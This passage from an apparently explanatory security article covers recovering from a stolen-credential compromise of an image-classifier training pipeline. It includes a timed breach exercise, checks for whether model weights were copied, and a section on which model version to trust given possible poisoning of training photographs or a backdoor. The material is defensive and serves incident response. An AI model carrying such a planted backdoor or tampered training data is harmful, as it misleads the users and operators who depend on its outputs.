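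The team should also immediately withdraw any release it knows is malicious and post a short warning to users. Withdrawals can disrupt users too. Trivy's maintainers broke some pipelines when they removed all but one version of `setup-trivy`. Warnings need useful detail as much as speed. Aqua published its first advisories quickly, but users waited 13 days for a useful level of detail, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

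### A timed exercise

Suppose the classifier team has the log store and alerts, but its pipeline still uses the four standing keys from the first inventory, which any workflow can read. A thief has a developer's GitHub token. All times are on a Thursday.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The thief's workflow runs on a new branch and copies the four keys |
| 02:11 | The thief deletes the run and the branch |
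| 02:14 | The thief creates a new cloud key, and the alert wakes an engineer |
| 02:22 | The engineer disables workflows and uploads, and sets production to stay on its current image |
| 02:26 | The engineer checks the saved logs and disconnects the GPU machine, which ends that night's training |
| 02:30 | The engineer suspends the developer's GitHub account |
| 02:31 | The thief changes a role's trust policy to accept any AWS account; the engineer misses the alert |
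| 02:36 | From the emergency account, the engineer revokes the four keys and the thief's new one |
| 03:05 | The engineer finds the changed policy, restores it and ends the role's sessions |
| 03:30 | A second search finds no other new keys or trust rules |
| 09:00 | The team starts rebuilding the GPU machine and deletes all caches |

The thief could still use the open role for 29 minutes after the engineer revoked every key. Disabling the administrator key at 02:22 would have prevented this, because the thief needed that key to change the policy nine minutes later. A team can run this exercise in a test account and time each step. For many teams, the slowest step will probably be working out where a key is used.

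### Were the weights copied?

The storage log is the best evidence of theft, but AWS doesn't record reads of individual files unless the customer turns this on. Suppose the log shows eight 50 MB reads from an unfamiliar address, each covering a different part of a 400 MB weights file. Together they make up the whole file, so the thief has the weights.

If the log shows no such reads, the team still has to check the other places where the weights exist. The container image includes them, so the team also has to check the registry's download log. The GPU machine has a copy on its disk, and a large outbound transfer that night would be suspicious. If one of these logs is missing, the team can't rule out theft and should plan as if the weights had been stolen, which revoking keys would not undo.

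### Which model can the team trust?

The team starts by looking for the thief's earliest action, which may have happened well before the first alert. Here, the logs show that someone at an unfamiliar IP address used the developer's token to copy the repository at 22:40 on Tuesday.

| Model, trained from 1 a.m. | Weights match the saved digest | All inputs from before 22:40 on Tuesday | Decision |
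|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Return to production |
| Wednesday | Yes | No | Withdraw |
| Thursday | No finished model | No | Discard |

Wednesday's weights match their digest, but the thief could have altered a photograph or script before training. The team could run both models on the same photographs and examine any disagreements. This might expose crude tampering but could easily miss a backdoor.

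The attacker may have been active before the earliest action in the logs, so restoring a model from a week earlier adds a margin of safety. For a product-photo classifier, this does little harm because a slightly old model is only slightly less accurate. Fraudsters change their methods all the time, so an old fraud detector could miss new kinds of fraud, and the team might have to retrain it before putting it back into service.

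Before retraining, the team uses the storage log to find every photograph added or changed after 22:40 on Tuesday, and restores or removes the ones it can't explain. If each night's training continues from the previous night's weights, the team has to restart from Tuesday's model, because a backdoor in Wednesday's could carry over. The team also has to build a new container image for the new weights, using the reviewed source and a clean agent.

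### How an outsider can judge a recovery

A good incident report includes how the attacker got in and the dates of the first and last known access, so that customers can work out how long they were exposed. 1Password, which makes a password manager, disclosed in November 2026 that an attacker had used an employee's GitHub account to push malicious code to its backend services. The company didn't explain in its post how the attacker got that access or when it ended, according to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026).

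The report should also state that the company revoked every credential the attacker could have reached, and when it did so. "We rotated the affected secrets" is weaker because it relies on the company's guess about which secrets were affected. After its second failure, the Trivy project reported a full reset that invalidated all earlier credentials (itaysk, 2026, *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*).

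Another test of a recovery is whether the company removed any access the attacker created. 1Password reported doing this as well as revoking the stolen token. A company that mentions only replacing passwords and keys may not have checked whether the attacker changed any trust rules.

Outsiders can check some claims themselves, such as whether a project has replaced its public signing key, whether its tags point to the original commits, and whether a clean build matches the published package. Khan's evidence about Aqua's token came from public run records.

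For everything else, an independent investigation is better evidence than the company's own assurance, if the investigators could examine the cloud accounts and build machines as well as the code. Both Aqua and 1Password hired outside experts. One Trivy user asked the maintainers how confident they were that everything was clean, and whether any "twilight zones" remained. A convincing answer would list which logs were missing and what the company replaced as a result.

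A quiet week proves little. Aqua's attacker came back after about three weeks the first time and three days the second.
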